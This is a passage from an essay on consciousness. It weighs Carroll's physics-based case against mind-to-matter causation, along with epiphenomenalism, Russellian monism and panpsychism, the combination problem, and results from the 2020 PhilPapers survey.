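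Another possibility is that particles have mental states of their own. Carroll imagines electrons that can be "happy" or "sad", and points out that this would change how often they scatter off one another. Chemistry provides a simpler test. The lowest orbital in an atom holds two electrons, because an electron has two possible states of spin. If each could also be happy or sad, the orbital would hold four, and beryllium would be an inert gas like helium instead of a metal.

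Carroll concedes that experiments have not ruled out every exception. Physicists usually collide a few particles at a time, so a law that applied only to very complex arrangements could have gone undetected. In *Consciousness and Downward Causation*, he discusses one such view, which he attributes to John Searle, that the laws of physics include feedback from conscious wholes. He considers it very unlikely. By the standards of particle physics, a brain is nearly empty, with fewer than one particle in every 100,000 cubes whose sides are the electron's Compton wavelength, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres. Almost all of the brain is therefore too far from any one electron to matter to its behaviour.

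This doesn't quite refute strong emergence, because Carroll measures the theory's range by energy and a strong emergentist thinks complexity matters too. But physicists have no other evidence that it does, and strong emergentists have not written an equation for what would change. Carroll and Parola reasonably ask them to be far more precise.

Chalmers thinks that quantum mechanics may offer a way out. If conscious states can never be in superposition, a brain would collapse into a definite state whenever it was about to become conscious of two outcomes at once. This version of Wigner's idea would have testable consequences, because it affects when collapse happens. But if the usual probabilities still hold, the outcome is random and the woman's headache doesn't make her any more likely to reach for an aspirin, a difficulty Chalmers himself notes. If the headache does change the probabilities,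 quantum mechanics fails in her brain, as Carroll says it must.

Carroll's argument therefore counts against interactionist dualism and strong emergence with physical effects. It doesn't apply to physicalism or illusionism, which leave the laws of physics unchanged, or to the view that experience has no physical effects.

### The price of having no effects

This last view is epiphenomenalism. If it is true, the woman's pain doesn't make her rub her forehead, and her brain would have moved her hand in the same way even if she had felt nothing. Chalmers points out that no observation contradicts this, since we would see feelings regularly followed by actions whether or not the feelings caused the actions.

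If feelings do nothing, however, their fit with actions is hard to explain. William James asked in the nineteenth century why harmful things should then generally hurt and beneficial things feel pleasant. Evolution would have favoured animals that pulled away from fire even if burning had felt delightful. An epiphenomenalist can say that natural selection shaped brains and that basic laws added the experiences, but then it is only luck that the laws added suitable ones. Chalmers grants that his side still has something to explain.

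The view also undermines reports of experience. On this view, when Mary leaves her room and says, "So that's what red looks like", the look of red does not cause her to say it. Her zombie twin would say the same for the same physical reasons. Carroll compares a person, on this view, to a zombie carrying a sealed box marked "mental stuff". Opening the box would affect the zombie's behaviour, which the view rules out. He concludes that the zombie argument defeats itself, because it relies on introspection and implies that introspection is unreliable.

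Chalmers replies that an experience can be part of a belief about itself, so it doesn't have to cause the belief. A zombie would lack that belief, even if it claimed to have it. His reply makes the view consistent, but the view still implies that experience has never caused anyone, including Chalmers, to write about it. That seems harder to accept than an unexplained identity.

### Experience as the inner nature of matter

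Bertrand Russell suggested a way to give experience a role without changing any physical law. He observed in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physicists describe what things do and how they are related, but leave open what they are in themselves. The rules of chess likewise fix how a bishop moves, but a real bishop must also be made of something. According to the view now called Russellian monism, matter is in this sense made of experience, or of something that experience is built from. Panpsychism is the version in which basic things such as electrons have simple experiences.

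This view is attractive because it lets experience matter while all the laws of physics remain true, since experience underlies every physical cause. On this view, Mary had something to learn because her books left out this inner nature. Carroll's point about happy and sad electrons doesn't refute the view, provided that all electrons have the same inner nature. In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) replies to Carroll with another version, in which the cosmos as a whole has mental properties and the known laws stay the same.

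But this gives experience only a limited role. If every electron had a different inner nature but obeyed the same equations, people would say and do exactly what they do now. Experience would produce the woman's words, but what the experience was like would make no difference to which words she used.

The most serious difficulty for the view that particles have experiences is the combination problem. A brain contains about 10²⁷ particles, yet a person with a headache feels a single headache. William James argued in 1890 that if twelve men stand together and each thinks of one word of a sentence, nobody thinks the whole sentence, however hard each man concentrates. We know how small masses add up to a large one, but we have no idea how small experiences could add up to a larger one that belongs to a new subject. Ordinary matter also consists almost entirely of electrons and two kinds of quark,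 so a few inner qualities would have to produce every colour, smell and pain.

Entanglement gives particles a joint state, but that alone would not explain why the headache belongs to the woman and not to the room, because decoherence also entangles the particles in her brain with the air and light around it. Starting with the whole cosmos, as Simpson does, reverses the problem, which becomes how a single mind comes to include many separate ones.

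Chalmers finds Russellian monism appealing, but he calls the combination problem easily the most serious one for the view and leaves it open. Russellian monists have not yet solved the hard problem. They no longer have to explain how experience arises from matter that has none, but they still have no account of how a person's experience arises from the experience of particles.

### What philosophers believe

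The PhilPapers survey asked philosophers about these questions in October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 it invited, 1,785 completed it. About 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32 per cent towards its denial. Around a thousand also answered a more detailed question about consciousness:

| View of consciousness | Accepted or leaned towards it (per cent) |
|---|---|
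| Functionalism | 33.0 |
| Dualism | 22.0 |
| Identity theory | 13.3 |
| Panpsychism | 7.5 |
| Eliminativism | 4.5 |
| Other | 22.7 |

The figures add up to more than 100 because some people chose several views.

Of the respondents, 16 per cent thought zombies inconceivable, 37 per cent thought them conceivable but impossible, and 24 per cent thought them possible. The most common way to resist the conceivability argument is therefore to deny, as Papineau does, that whatever is conceivable is possible. About 62 per cent said that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 30 per cent said that there isn't. If the people who answered each question were similar, many physicalists must think that the hard problem is real.

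In the blog post *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), a supporter of panpsychism welcomes the view's becoming a standard option, after its absence from the first survey in 2009. That absence is weaker evidence of a change than it sounds, because the 2009 survey had no question asking people to choose between theories of consciousness. The post also notes that only 2 per cent of those who answered a new question about other minds said that any particles are conscious, far fewer than favoured panpsychism. It suggests that people were thinking about evidence from neuroscience when they answered one question and about the hard problem when they answered the other. Some may also have had in mind a version of panpsychism in which particles have only the ingredients of experience, or in which the cosmos is conscious but its particles are not.
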